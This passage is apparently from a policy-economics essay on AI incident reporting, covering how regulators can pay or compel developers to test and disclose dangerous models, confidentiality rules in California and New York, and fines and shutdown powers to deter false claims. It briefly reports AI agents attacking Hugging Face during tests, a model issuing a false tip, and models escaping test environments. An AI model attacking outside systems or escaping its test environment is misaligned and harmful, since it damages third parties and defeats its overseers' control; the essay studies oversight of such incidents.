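Most of the theorems assume that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Anthropic also seems not to have known about the false tip in Philadelphia before finding it. Developers surely know more than regulators about their models' test scores, but they may know little more than outsiders about what a model will do in untested situations. In that case, an overseer has to pay the developer to investigate as well as report, or require it to do both.

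To pay for the search, the overseer needs a good estimate of how common dangerous models are. In the earlier example, a developer that started from a 30 per cent chance of danger would run a test costing 1 if the overseer paid 3.33 for a correct "dangerous" and 1.43 for a correct "safe". Suppose the true chance is 10 per cent and the developer knows it. Before the cost of the test, testing now earns the developer only 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33 more than guessing "safe". Since the test costs 1, the developer will skip it and say "safe", which will be right nine times in ten. To get it to test, the overseer would have to pay 10 for a correct "dangerous".

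Official statistics won't provide that estimate soon. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will count only incidents that met a threshold the Hugging Face attack did not reach.

### What happens after an admission

A developer that discloses something today will deal with the same governments next year, and they may use what it told them. After OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Arnold and Llerena observe that while most reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. This gives other developers a reason to keep embarrassing incidents private.

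Disclosure has sometimes served a developer's interests, however. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher, although it had opposed an earlier, stricter bill in the state. One possible reason is that a company already under scrutiny has little to lose from a rule that also exposes its competitors.

The states do bind themselves in one respect, confidentiality. Both California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. New York's office may pass both to other parts of government, but the clause that lets California pass on incident reports doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena dislike such limits because the summaries may contain the very information national security officials need. But the limits may also make developers more willing to write frank summaries, and there is no evidence yet on how large either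 effect is.

No agency can promise that the law will stay the same. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on November 18, cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. It recommends that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor has already signed bills to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

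A power to shut models down would make reports more useful, but it would also give developers more to lose by being honest. An admission that now brings bad publicity could then bring the full loss of $10 million. If the state could both fine a developer caught lying and restrict its model, it would have to catch at least 10/(10 + F) of false claims to deter lying, where F is the fine in millions of dollars. That is ten lies in eleven under California's present cap of $1 million, and two in five with a fine of $15 million. The recommended independent testing would have to be very thorough to reach the higher figure. A larger fine would achieve much of the same effect for less money, if the state could collect it.
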